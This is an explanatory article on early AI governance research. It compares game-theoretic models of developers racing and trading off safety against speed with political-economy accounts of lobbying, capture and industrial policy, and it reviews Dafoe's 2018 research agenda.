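# Game-theoretic race models and the political economy of technology in early AI governance

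## What are the two approaches?

AI governance is the study of how institutions, laws and norms can steer the building and use of artificial intelligence. It became a research field between about 2016 and 2020, when AI was improving quickly and very few laws dealt with it. Many of its early researchers described AI development as a race in which companies or countries compete to reach a powerful technology first, and each is tempted to skip safety work because it takes time. An older body of research, the political economy of technology, examines how interests, institutions and state power shape which technologies people build and under what rules. In this view, the same companies also lobby and seek subsidies, and the same governments buy from, sponsor and regulate them. The two approaches give different reasons for expecting companies and governments to act in particular ways, and by late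 2026 there is a record to check them against.

### The early field

Much of the early work came from the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded at Oxford in 2005. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, dates the institute's Governance of AI Program, led by Allan Dafoe, to 2017. The program became the Center for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in 2018, which GovAI gives as its founding year, and left the university in 2021. It was tiny, with five full-time core researchers and a network of affiliates according to its annual report (GovAI, 2018). In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*, Dafoe spoke of almost a dozen people, perhaps including some of the affiliates. Most of the funding came from philanthropists.

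Cambridge had two sister centres: the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which opened in 2012, and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which opened in 2016 with a grant of £10 million. The third group was the policy team at OpenAI, a San Francisco laboratory that has since become a frontier developer (a company that builds the most capable AI models of its time). Members of the team published research on competition between laboratories, including OpenAI.

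These people read one another and met at the same workshops. *Artificial Intelligence governance, ethics, and foresight*, a University of Cambridge submission to the British research assessment, claims that the university's researchers influenced the charter OpenAI issued in April 2018. Universities write such submissions to show impact, so the claim deserves some caution. However, in the charter, OpenAI does promise to stop competing with another safety-conscious project and help it if that project comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, which closely fits the race literature. This public promise is a voluntary commitment, which no law enforces.

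In *AI Governance*, a research agenda for newcomers, Dafoe (2018) named four sources of catastrophe. Surveillance, lie detection and autonomous weapons could make a totalitarian government almost impossible to remove. AI could upset the military balance and lead to a war between great powers. Developers could build superhuman systems whose aims conflict with human values. Dafoe thought this danger much greater if laboratories were racing, since safety measures probably cost time and money. Finally, every actor could gradually give up things it values to stay competitive. Dafoe added that focusing on extreme risks did not imply that they were probable.

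Timing was another worry. *Strategic Research Center for Artificial Intelligence Policy*, the Future of Life Institute's undated proposal for a joint Oxford–Cambridge centre, notes that policy on nuclear fission came after the technology, and warns that safety strategies for superhuman AI might take decades to put in place.

### Why a race came to mind

A race model is a formal or informal model in which competitors try to reach a technology first and can gain speed by giving up safety. Such models were appealing in 2018 because competition over AI already resembled a textbook game, with one large prize and few contestants. Dafoe asked readers to imagine a laboratory that expects to achieve superhuman abilities in strategic fields such as cyber-operations, persuasion or AI research after 6 to 24 months of intense effort. The first to succeed might gain an enormous advantage, and coming second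 might be worth little. Only a few laboratories, and perhaps two or three states, looked able to compete.

There was also little else to study. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), a paper by members of OpenAI's team, found little regulation aimed at AI. Political economists had few AI laws whose drafting they could trace and no long series of agency decisions to compare with what industry wanted, while a game-theoretic model could be built without such records.

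Training probably mattered too, though how much is a guess. Sandberg lists FHI's disciplines as philosophy, computer science, mathematics and economics, and the University of Cambridge says that philosophers led or carried out all the Leverhulme research in its submission. People trained in those fields readily turn to stylised cases with a few rational agents. Dafoe is the exception. CISAC's *Governing the AI Revolution*, the notice of a talk at Stanford, introduces him as a political scientist at Yale. But students of international relations have a long tradition of writing about arms races, and the same notice singles out an international arms race as a danger to overcome. Dafoe also expected security to dominate, or at least heavily shape, economic considerations once AI brought strategic military benefits.

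Some members of the field questioned the idea of an AI race. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge warned in 2018 that talk of a race could make development less responsible. Askell and colleagues pointed out that much of the discussion assumed a finishing line, whereas AI companies might keep trying to stay ahead of one another for years. They also conceded that being first might bring little advantage, because latecomers can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes.

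### The prisoner's dilemma

Game theory is the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. A game consists of players, each player's options, and a payoff (a number for how good the outcome is) for each player under every combination of options. In the best-known game, the prisoner's dilemma, each of two prisoners gets a lighter sentence by informing on the other, but both would do better if both kept silent than if both informed.

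Here is the same structure with two AI companies, A and B. Each can be careful and test its system fully before release, or be hasty. The numbers are invented, and only their order matters. A's payoff is listed first in each cell.

| | B is careful | B is hasty |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A is hasty** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Suppose A expects B to be careful. Then A gets 3 by being careful and 4 by being hasty, so it hurries. If A expects B to be hasty, it gets 1 by being careful and 2 by being hasty, so it still hurries. B reasons the same way, so both end up with 2, although each would get 3 if both were careful. Mutual haste is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only its own. Mutual care is unstable because either company could get 4 by hurrying while the other stayed careful.

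How far would trust help? Askell and colleagues write the condition in general form. Let *p* be the probability that the other company is careful. Let *a* be the payoff when both are careful, *b* the payoff of being the only careful one, *c* that of being the only hasty one, and *d* the payoff when both are hasty. Care then pays if

*p·a + (1 − p)·b > p·c + (1 − p)·d.*

With the numbers in the table, the left side is 1 + 2*p* and the right side is 2 + 2*p*. Haste scores one point more than care whatever the value of *p*, so even complete trust does not make care the better choice. Suppose instead that customers punish a company for being hasty when its rival is careful, so that *c* falls from 4 to 2. The right side becomes 2, and care is the better choice when *p* exceeds one half. In this second game, mutual care and mutual haste are both equilibria, and which one results depends on how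 much the companies trust each other. Which game AI companies face therefore matters a great deal, but the algebra cannot determine it.

Race researchers were mostly concerned with a race to the bottom, in which each competitor lowers its standards because the others might lower theirs. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman developed the best-known formal model of it for AI. Such competition need not harm anyone outside the game. Askell and colleagues note that a price war has the same structure for the companies that fight it, and their customers benefit from it. In a safety race, however, people outside the game bear part of the damage, and the game's payoff table does not include their losses.

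### The political economy of technology

The second approach has no single founding model. Four of its strands bear on AI.

Researchers who study regulatory capture examine whose interests an agency's decisions serve. Capture means steering regulation towards the regulated industry's interest and away from the public's. In American air travel, a familiar case, the Civil Aeronautics Board decided from 1938 until deregulation in 1978 which airlines could fly between states and what they could charge. In those forty years it let in no new major carrier, and passengers on many routes paid more than they would have in an open market. The airlines' extra income was a rent, which is income above what a competitive market would pay, often protected by a rule or a barrier to entry. To prove capture, one has to show whose pressure produced the rules. High fares alone are not enough, because officials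 may sincerely have believed that open competition would ruin the airlines.

Lobbying research covers the stage before an agency has anything to enforce. It examines who spends money and effort on a law, what they ask for, and how much of it they get. When Vermont required labels on genetically engineered food, manufacturers pressed Congress for a single national standard, and in 2016 Congress passed one that overrode Vermont's law, an effect called preemption. A company that loses in one state legislature can therefore still win in Congress, and it may publicly support regulation while doing so.

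In industrial policy, the government takes the initiative, using tools such as subsidies, procurement, tariffs and public investment to try to change which industries a country has. Researchers study what a state is trying to build, how it does so, and who receives the money. Airbus, for example, exists because European governments wanted an aircraft industry that could compete with Boeing and lent money to develop its planes. Some scholars define industrial policy more broadly. The AI Now Institute, an American research organisation, includes competition policy and observes that governments often combine support for AI with weak regulation. Export controls, which are legal limits on selling listed goods to listed countries or buyers, can serve similar ends by holding back a foreign industry. In AI, these goods are mainly chips.

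Finally, some researchers study national innovation systems to explain why some countries get more out of an invention than others. A national innovation system consists of the firms, universities, agencies and sources of finance that produce and spread new technology in a country, and the links between them. Hybrid maize spread across the American Midwest because public colleges and private breeders developed varieties, seed companies sold them, and county advisers showed farmers what the varieties could do. The farmers' adoption of the maize is an example of diffusion, the spread of a technology into use across an economy as distinct from its invention, which a race model with a single winning moment leaves out.

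### Where the approaches really differ

The two approaches differ in which players, payoffs and institutions they include in the game. The division is not between mathematicians and students of history and institutions. Economists built models of patent races decades before anyone applied them to AI, and Askell and colleagues rely on that literature, including work by Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz from 1980 and by Gene Grossman and Carl Shapiro from 1985. Strategic-trade theory, which informs much thinking about subsidies, treats governments as players who consider each other's support when choosing their own. Dafoe's account of race dynamics, meanwhile, contains no equations.

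A fine would change the outcome in the table above. If a regulator fined any hasty company 2 points, haste would earn 2 against a careful rival and 0 against a hasty one. Care would still earn 3 and 1, so both companies would choose care. Race researchers were well aware that regulation could have this effect. Askell and colleagues ask why drug companies, which also gain from reaching the market early, do not race to the bottom on safety. They think the most plausible answer is that regulation, liability and market pressure make the companies bear more of the cost of failures. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019) cites the American nuclear industry, which set up and paid for its own safety inspectorate after the Three Mile Island accident.

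A political economist would accept the arithmetic and ask who sets the fine. If the companies can lobby to cut it from 2 points to half a point, rushing becomes worthwhile again. The rule might instead be a testing requirement that costs A, the larger company, half a point and costs B more than it could ever earn, so B leaves the market. A then has good reason to campaign for the requirement even if the tests prevent no accidents, because it keeps the whole market and the rent that comes with it. Much of the race literature treats regulation as a remedy for the game, while political economy also treats it as something the companies compete to shape.

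### How to compare them fairly

Anyone comparing the two approaches in 2026 knows how events turned out and can easily read that knowledge back into old texts. A theory should therefore get credit only for what its supporters published before the event in question, which for the main test means before 2020. The AI Now Institute's essays on industrial policy discuss events of early 2024, so they are useful for defining terms but are not evidence that anyone foresaw the subsidies they describe.

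An early date is not enough, because much of this writing is conditional. Askell and colleagues say they are analysing pessimistic scenarios in which the first mover has at least a moderate advantage, not making predictions. If there turned out to be no such advantage, careful behaviour by companies would not refute their analysis, so the condition has to be checked along with the outcome. Older work on capture and lobbying is about other industries, and someone has to apply its claims to AI. Because a person who already knows the outcome can interpret the claims to fit it, each step in applying them has to be shown.

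The most useful predictions are those on which two theories disagree, because the outcome then favors one over the other. Suppose an AI company calls for regulation of its own industry, as Microsoft did for facial recognition in 2018. In the game with the fine, both companies end up with 3 instead of 2, so companies caught in a race have reason to ask for the rule themselves. The large company in the second version also asks for a rule, so the call alone is almost no evidence for one explanation over the other. We might tell them apart by checking whether the rule would bind the company that proposes it, what it would cost smaller rivals, and whether the company still supports it once a legislature has written it down.

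People who hear a prediction may act on it, which complicates the comparison. A laboratory that took precautions because of the race literature could make that literature look wrong. OpenAI's charter shows that this is a real possibility. A comparison that counts only successful forecasts would also make both approaches look better than they are, so it has to include failed predictions and important events that neither approach gave anyone reason to expect.

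## How do the race models work?

In the prisoner's dilemma, each company is either careful or hasty, but real developers can be careful to any degree, differ in skill, and may have several rivals. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman 2013; published in a journal in 2016) includes all three features in its model. Several later race models build directly on it.

### The basic model

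A number of teams, *n*, compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and a maximum μ, with every value equally likely. Each also chooses a level of safety *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins. The winner's AI then works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, regardless of the losers' precautions.

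A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. If another team wins and its AI works, the losing team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, or how much a team loses when another team succeeds. When *e* is 0, a team does not mind who wins, and when *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. Two companies that want the same market can have high enmity without hating each other.

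The maximum μ determines how much skill matters compared with haste, because total safety always lowers a team's score by one point. If μ is 10, most teams are so far apart in skill that dropping every precaution would rarely change who wins. A team that takes clearly fewer precautions than its rivals will always beat them if μ is 0.1.

In the first case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the state of AI research when they wrote, because organisations knew their own resources but nobody knew how hard AI would be or which approach would work. All the teams are in the same position, so we can look for a Nash equilibrium in which they all choose the same *s*. Each team then wins with probability 1/*n*.

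If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε (epsilon), its score rises by ε and its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, because capabilities are spread evenly along a range of length μ. The team can expect a payoff of *s* if it wins and (1 − *e*)*s* if a rival wins. The difference is *es*, so the cut brings an expected gain of ε·*es*/μ.

The cut also has a cost. With probability 1/*n* the team would have won anyway, and in that case its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster, by ε. This costs the team ε/*n*. While the gain exceeds the cost, the team keeps cutting, and while the cost exceeds the gain, it adds precautions. At the equilibrium they are equal:

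*es*/μ = 1/*n*, so *s* = μ/(*en*).

If μ is larger than *en*, the formula gives a value of *s* above 1, and the teams choose total safety. Otherwise the risk of disaster is 1 − μ/(*en*). Extra teams increase this risk. With ten teams instead of five, each is half as likely to win and therefore half as likely to suffer from its own carelessness, so it takes half the precautions.

In the private-information case, each team knows its own capability and nobody else's. A team with capability *x* then chooses

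*s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1),

again with a ceiling of 1. Weak teams take the fewest precautions. They will probably lose, so they give up little by making an unlikely victory more dangerous. With two teams and full enmity, a team with a capability of 0.9 chooses a safety of 0.45, and one with 0.2 chooses 0.1. The more capable team still wins. The worst outcomes come when even the best team is weak.

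In the public-information case, everyone knows everyone's capability, and only the gap between the two best teams matters. Armstrong and colleagues call this gap Δ (delta). The leader's safety is Δ/*e*, up to 1, where *e* is the level of enmity. Take two teams with full enmity and capabilities of 0.9 and 0.8. The weaker team regards the leader's success as no better than a disaster, so it has nothing to lose by dropping all its precautions, which would give it a score of 0.8. To stay ahead, the leader can have a safety of at most 0.1, which means a 90% risk of disaster. Against a rival with a capability of 0.2, its safety could be 0.7. When enmity is lower, the weaker team would rather lose to a careful leader than win with a dangerous AI, so the leader can take more precautions.

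Averaging over all the capabilities the teams might have, the formulas give these risks of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | μ | No information | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

### Why more information can raise the risk

The race is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. In the first row of the table, every team then chooses a safety of 0.5. Once each team knows its own capability, only the strongest possible team still chooses 0.5, and all the others choose less. This is surprising, because a team that learns it is strong might be expected to take more precautions and make up for the weak teams' cuts. But those cuts push the scores closer together, so a small cut in safety lets a team overtake more rivals, which gives strong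 teams a reason to cut too.

Public information lets teams relax if they learn they are far apart, but leads them to cut almost all safety precautions if they learn they are close. In the first two rows these effects happen to cancel out, so the risk is the same as with private information. Public information is safer than private information when enmity is lower, as in the third row, and more dangerous when skill matters more, as in the fourth. High risk under private information requires every team to be weak, which becomes very unlikely as μ grows, whereas under public information it requires only that the best two teams be close in capability.

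Armstrong and colleagues' formulas show that it is always safest for teams to know nothing about capabilities, but whether private or public information is safer depends on enmity and μ. Their abstract makes the stronger claim that danger increases the more the teams know about each other's capabilities and their own. In the body of the paper, they acknowledge the dependence on enmity and μ, and suggest that teams share knowledge when both are low and keep it to themselves when either is higher. They also note that secrecy can get in the way of building trust.

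A similar exception applies to the number of teams. When information is private and μ is high, extra teams reduce the risk because a larger field is less likely to have a weak winner.

### Luck, waiting and changes in enmity

In the basic model, the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck. In its model of two states, the chance of winning depends on the lead and on a number called decisiveness. If decisiveness is 6, a state whose score is 0.1 higher than its rival's wins about 65% of the time, and if decisiveness is 50, it wins 99% of the time. As decisiveness grows without limit, the results approach those of Armstrong and colleagues.

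Luck makes cutting corners less rewarding, so a less decisive race is usually safer. Decisiveness also affects whether public or private information is riskier. In an example with an enmity of 0.9, public information is riskier only when decisiveness is above about 6. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low while nobody knows how to build a technology and high when it is an improved version of something that exists. They use the atomic bomb as an example. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 required ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing key results on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the American government spent heavily on the project. The government later went ahead with the first test even though some physicists still worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere.

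Emery-Xu and colleagues also match their model to four historical cases, but as illustrations rather than tests, and the missile race of the 1950s fits awkwardly. States in the model may lack information about a rival, but their beliefs about what is likely are correct on average. The US Air Force wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and in 1961 the Americans learned that they had 40 missiles and the Soviets had 4.

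States can also wait to deploy a technology until they understand it better. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) examines when they choose to deploy it too early, and finds that a narrowing gap between rivals can raise or lower the risk. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the state behind is not very capable, that state holds back until it catches up, so a close race is more dangerous. If hostility is high and the state behind is fairly capable, it gambles on early deployment, and the shared risk falls once it has caught up. When states are avoiding the riskiest technologies, safety research that makes those technologies safer also encourages their use, which can cancel the benefit or even increase the total risk.

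Finally, policy might reduce enmity. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) considered what would happen if every company promised to donate part of any enormous profits from AI. If companies pledge half and value the donations as highly as their own success, each loses less when a rival wins, and effective enmity falls by half. For two fully hostile teams with public information and μ = 1, this lowers the risk of disaster from 67% to 42%.

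### A race over many rounds

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) uses evolutionary game theory, in which players copy whatever has worked well for others instead of calculating the best choice. In its model, 100 virtual developers race in pairs. Each round, a safe developer pays a cost and advances one step, while an unsafe one pays nothing and advances *v* steps (*v* > 1). The first to complete *W* steps wins a prize *B*, which the two share if they finish together. Each round also brings a smaller benefit *b* from products along the way. A developer that is always unsafe faces a probability *r* of a setback that wipes out all its earnings. It also earns nothing in any round in which others discover its conduct.

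When the race is short, the prize outweighs everything else. In one example the prize is 10,000 and the race takes 100 steps, so the prize is worth 100 per step, while each round brings a benefit of only 4. Two safe developers each earn *B*/(2*W*) per round. Two unsafe ones finish sooner and earn *v* times as much per round, but keep it only with probability 1 − *r*. Both are therefore better off being safe when

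*r* > 1 − 1/*v*.

Imitation may still lead them elsewhere, because an unsafe developer that meets a safe one takes the whole prize. Suppose developers are equally likely to meet either kind of opponent. Half the time, safe developers share a prize, and half the time they get nothing. Unsafe ones share a prize or win a whole one, *v* times as quickly, if they escape a setback. Adding up these payoffs, safe conduct spreads only when

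*r* > 1 − 1/(3*v*).

If unsafe developers are one and a half times as fast as safe ones, the thresholds for setback risk are 0.33 and 0.78. Above 0.78, developers choose safety on their own, so a safety rule changes nothing. Between 0.33 and 0.78, which Han and colleagues call the dilemma zone, developers would all be better off if everyone were safe, but they copy the unsafe ones, so a rule helps. Below 0.33, they earn more by taking the risk, and a rule makes them worse off.

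In a long race the danger from regulation is greater. If the race takes a million steps instead of 100, the prize is worth almost nothing per round and the developers care mainly about selling products. With a safety cost of 1 and a discovery chance of one half, two safe developers earn 1 each per round. Two unsafe developers earn 1.5 each on average before allowing for setbacks, so they do better than two safe ones if the setback risk is below one third. Yet the population still becomes safe, because an unsafe developer so often loses its market to a safe one. Han and colleagues conclude that policy should encourage risk-taking in this case, for example by monitoring less.

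That conclusion depends on whose welfare counts. "Social welfare" here is the average payoff of the developers. An extension spreads the damage from a setback, but only among the participants in the race. Neither version includes outsiders, such as people who lose a job or are injured because of an unsafe system. If outsiders were included, regulation would help across a wider range of risks than the thresholds suggest.

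With more than two developers in a short race, the dilemma zone grows and the zone where safe behavior spreads by itself disappears, since one unsafe developer is enough to win the prize. Han and colleagues also tested a cautious strategy that starts safe and then copies the opponent's last move. It works well in many repeated games but hardly helps in a short race, because an unsafe opponent gains a lead in the first round and keeps it.

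Two follow-up papers change the conditions of the race. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) lets safe developers slow down unsafe ones or speed up other safe ones, though doing either also slows them down. Punishment sometimes secured safety and sometimes held back useful innovation, while rewards did not hold it back. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) places developers in networks where a few have many connections and most have few. This made unsafe conduct rarer and reduced the need for regulation.

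### Five conditions for cooperation

Askell and colleagues were more interested in how companies might escape the race. They give a condition under which a company benefits from being careful. The condition has five terms that someone could try to change, and they name a factor for each.

| Factor | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | *p*, the chance that the other company is careful, rises | Companies let others see how they test their systems |
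| Shared upside | *a*, the payoff when both are careful, rises | Customers pay more for products they know to be safe |
| Low exposure | *b*, the payoff of being the only careful one, rises | A careful company keeps its customers although a hasty rival releases first |
| Low advantage | *c*, the payoff of being the only hasty one, falls | A regulator fines the hasty company |
| Shared downside | *d*, the payoff when both are hasty, falls | Courts make both pay for the harm they cause |

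These factors affect one another. Greater trust makes mutual care more likely, and better rewards for care give each company more reason to trust the other. But strengthening one of the five factors does not always encourage care. Suppose that mutual haste in the prisoner's dilemma now leads to a serious accident, so that *d* falls from 2 to 0. A company that expects a hasty rival will now be careful, because it gets 1 instead of 0. If it expects a careful rival, it will still hurry, because 4 is more than 3. Greater trust therefore makes care less attractive. Askell and colleagues mention games of this kind in their footnotes but set them aside.

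Askell and colleagues' model also has only one round, while real companies interact repeatedly and can punish broken promises, so they think it errs on the side of pessimism. They also assume that companies care only about profit in order to err on the side of pessimism. They do not find this assumption plausible, and they warn that treating companies as if they care only about profit can make them behave that way.

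*The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (LaCroix and Mohseni, 2020) models voluntary ethics guidelines, of which another survey had counted 84. Researchers in the model work in groups rather than competing to win a race, and following a guideline costs each of them something. If too few in a group follow it, everyone there may lose part of what they have. A researcher has reason to follow the guideline only if doing so would bring the group up to the number needed and the expected loss is greater than the cost. Otherwise, the researcher does better by leaving it to others. Each person's choice is more likely to be decisive in a small group, and in the simulations cooperation is most successful when groups are small, the cost is low and people think failure would be serious. This suggests that a short guideline for a few laboratories is more likely to be followed than a long one for the whole field.

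### What came from economics

Economists had long modelled patent races, in which companies spend money on research and the first to make an invention gets the largest reward. Dasgupta and Stiglitz argued that a monopolist would outspend its challengers to keep a second company out of the market. Grossman and Shapiro, and then Christopher Harris and John Vickers in 1987, found that companies compete hardest when they are close together. Askell and colleagues point out that Armstrong and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about safety.

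Patent races waste money because several companies do the same research, but they also encourage innovation, which may well be worth the waste. The public would often welcome extra speed in a patent race. AI race models added the possibility that the invention can harm everyone if the winner has hurried, which makes extra speed dangerous.

Naudé and Dimitri (2018), in *The race for an artificial general intelligence*, stayed closer to economics and used an all-pay contest, which works like an auction in which the losers must also pay their bids. Weak teams do not enter, because they would probably spend a great deal and win nothing. The paper concludes that the number of competitors is unlikely to be very large, which would be good news in most versions of the basic model. However, Bova and colleagues note that Naudé and Dimitri's model leaves out safety.

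Naudé and Dimitri also found that if competitors can win a smaller prize along the way, someone is more likely to build the dominant system. They recommended taxing AI and using public procurement to reduce the rewards, raise the amount of research needed to compete and encourage cooperation. Making entry harder would also protect the companies already in the race, so a political economist would want to know who supported such a tax.

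### What the models leave out

Almost all these models treat a company or a state as a single decision-maker. They leave out arguments between safety teams and sales departments, investors' power to dismiss a chief executive, and disagreements between ministries. There is usually one prize, and winning it ends the game. Han and colleagues add income during the race, and Askell and colleagues consider races without a finish, but most of the results depend on a single large reward for coming first.

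Enmity is usually fixed as well. Stafford et al. and Emery-Xu et al. compare races with different levels of enmity, and Bova et al. let companies reduce it by contract. In the basic model, however, enmity does not rise when companies race or fall when they do business together. Two companies that share an investor, or buy computing power from each other, would need a different enmity value from two that do not, but nobody has a method for finding that value.

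The models also omit customers, suppliers and voters, so no buyer can refuse a dangerous product, no chip maker can raise its prices, and no government can lose an election over an accident. Askell and colleagues are a partial exception because they discuss consumers, courts and regulators at length, though they expect all three to be weaker in AI than in older industries. Buyers cannot easily judge whether a complex model is safe, and much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it. Courts are of limited use against a company whose product causes more damage than the company could ever pay for.

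The regulator is either absent, as in the basic model, or benevolent. Han and colleagues reduce it to little more than a probability of being caught. In Naudé and Dimitri's model, it collects a tax and places orders for the public good. Nobody lobbies the regulator, and it has no budget, party allegiance or preferred company. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that real competitors also advertise, lobby and collaborate. Later researchers have added some of the missing elements, such as a regulator or, in Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager's model, the price of computing power.

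### What the models predict

The works from before 2020 support at least six conditional predictions that someone could check.

| Prediction | Basis and condition | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The leading company takes fewer precautions as the next one gets closer | Armstrong and colleagues, if companies know roughly how capable their rivals are | Leaders test for as long, or longer, when their lead shrinks |
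| Companies take fewer precautions when strong new rivals enter | Armstrong and colleagues, except in some cases of private information | Precautions stay the same or increase after new rivals enter |
| Companies that gain from each other's success are more careful | Armstrong and colleagues, through lower enmity | Partners cut corners against each other as much as strangers do |
| Companies give up voluntary precautions that their rivals do not match | Askell and colleagues, if coming first is at least moderately valuable | Companies keep costly promises for years while rivals ignore theirs |
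| Only a few teams stay in the race | Naudé and Dimitri, if the winner takes everything | Many teams of similar strength keep competing for the lead |
| Governments compete for AI companies with lighter rules | Askell and colleagues, if companies can easily move | Governments tighten their rules without regard to what others do |

The prediction about governments is the weakest of these, because Askell and colleagues say only that national regulation could have this effect. Armstrong and colleagues write mostly about teams of developers, but they propose building trust between nations to reduce enmity, so they evidently thought the model could apply to states. If a state is treated as a team, the model predicts that its government will require less safety from its own developers when a hostile rival is close behind, and will be more willing to accept limits when it has a long lead. A government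 that tightened safety rules during a close contest would be evidence against the model, unless the rules did not slow development.

The later works can be tested only against events that came after them. Stafford and colleagues' work implies that a capable and very hostile state will deploy risky systems while it is still behind, whereas a moderately hostile one will wait until it has caught up. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) describe a bargain in which the leader shares some discoveries and the state behind gives up one kind of technology. They think such a pact can sometimes hold without outside enforcement. An agreement of this kind after 2022 would support their model, but the absence of one would prove little, since they claim only that it is sometimes possible.

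In the early models by Armstrong and colleagues and by Han and colleagues (2019), players cannot lobby for a rule, subsidise a team or cut off a rival's supplies, so the models give no basis for predicting these actions. Someone who believes in a race may well expect governments to take them, but that expectation comes from the general idea of rivalry, not from the equations.

Other claims are too vague to test. One is that information makes a race more dangerous. Public information can be better or worse than private information depending on enmity, the importance of skill and the role of luck, and nobody can measure these. An analyst could estimate enmity from how companies behave, but could then explain any behaviour by choosing a suitable number. Another claim is that regulation helps only in the dilemma zone, but to locate that zone a government would need to know the chance of a setback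 and how much speed a company gains by being unsafe. A single race also cannot confirm or refute a 67% risk of disaster.

Even the prediction that companies cut corners is hard to test. In the basic model, *s* is the probability of avoiding a disaster, so it can fall even if a company triples its safety staff, because its systems may become dangerous faster. The models also compare a company in a race with the same company under less pressure, and nobody can observe both at once. The fairest available test is to follow the same companies over time and see whether they reduce concrete precautions, such as the weeks they spend testing before a release, when a rival catches up.

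## How much political economy did early AI governance contain?

The race models leave out lobbying, and their regulators have no interests of their own. These omissions alone don't show that the early field as a whole overlooked politics and industry, and nobody seems to have published quite that criticism. Dafoe came closest in his 2018 agenda, where he wrote that the application of political science and political economy to AI governance "remains neglected". He wanted to fill the gap, and advised the field to learn and recruit from those disciplines instead of trying to reinvent good government.

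Some early AI governance researchers wrote about little besides companies and governments, so it is false to say that researchers ignored them. It is more accurate to say that they rarely studied how companies influence the rules they must follow.

### What Dafoe's agenda covers

GovAI called the agenda the most comprehensive attempt so far to introduce researchers to the field. Dafoe directed GovAI, so this is not a neutral assessment, but the agenda is still a good guide to what people in the field thought they should study.

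About two of the 53 pages in Dafoe's "AI Governance: A Research Agenda" deal with international political economy. Dafoe begins with oligopoly, a market in which a few companies make most of the sales. A company with better AI attracts more customers, the customers supply more data, and the data improve the AI. Developing a service is also expensive, while serving one more customer costs very little. A few companies could therefore earn most of the world's income from AI services. In another section he describes Google, Facebook and Amazon as near-monopolies associated with AI, and expects more and more people to demand a share of their wealth.

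Dafoe then turned to trade. Countries without an AI industry feared losing the most profitable part of the world economy, and strategic-trade theory gave their governments a reason to spend heavily on a national champion, a domestic company that can compete abroad. Governments were also looking for ways to take some of the rents from foreign companies. Dafoe's examples were the European Union's rulings against Apple and Google, and China's exclusion of Google and Facebook. He wondered whether a country like Canada could keep the returns on its investment in AI or would lose its researchers to Silicon Valley. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had recently opened two offices in Canada, which he took as a sign that well-informed companies saw a future there.

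Dafoe discusses industrial policy only briefly. He notes that more governments saw AI as a strategic industry and that this was leading to massive support for national champions. He also asks whether countries would compete to tax AI companies as little as possible, and whether a global tax system could stop them. Most of the discussion consists of questions. He does not predict which governments would spend the most or whether the spending would work, so later events can hardly prove him right or wrong.

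Race dynamics and ways to escape them take up about four pages, twice as much. Dafoe defines a technology race by the large gains that come from being ahead of others. He treats the claim that close races are more dangerous as a hypothesis to test, and cites a 2004 model by the economist Johannes Hörner in which competition is fiercest when the competitors are far apart. More than half of that space is about cooperation. He lists conditions that would make an international agreement more likely, such as easy verification and little danger from a partner who cheats. He also describes four possible international bodies, from the weakest, which would only set safety standards, to the strongest, which would control the dangerous technology itself.

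Dafoe does not mention lobbying or regulatory capture in the agenda. He cites Enron's accounting and Volkswagen's deception of emissions regulators as cases of companies breaking or evading rules, but gives no example of a company trying to write them. In his short section on regulation, the pressure comes from the public. His example is the Soviet satellite Sputnik. The Eisenhower administration tried to persuade Americans that it was unimportant, but within months public alarm had changed American technology policy. Dafoe names totalitarians and tyrannical majorities as those who might hijack a governing institution. He says that an international AI agency would need competence and good motives, but does not discuss how the companies under its authority might try to influence it.

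Dafoe's definition of governance is broad enough to cover lobbying, so it does not explain this omission. In slides from the following year, *AI Strategy, Policy, and Governance*, Dafoe (2019) described governance as the processes by which people make and carry out decisions, and distinguished it from good governance, which is effective, legitimate, inclusive and adaptive.

### Studies of states and companies

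Some of Dafoe's colleagues went much further into political economy than he did. Jeffrey Ding's *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, which FHI published in March 2018, is a study of industrial policy, specifically the Chinese government's July 2017 plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Ding compared the plan with China's earlier technology programmes and found that ministries, local governments, companies and university laboratories were pursuing their own interests within it. He put China's overall AI capability at about half that of the United States, with an advantage only in access to data. Neither finding fits a race model that treats China as one team close behind the leader. Ding later worked on how technologies spread through an economy.

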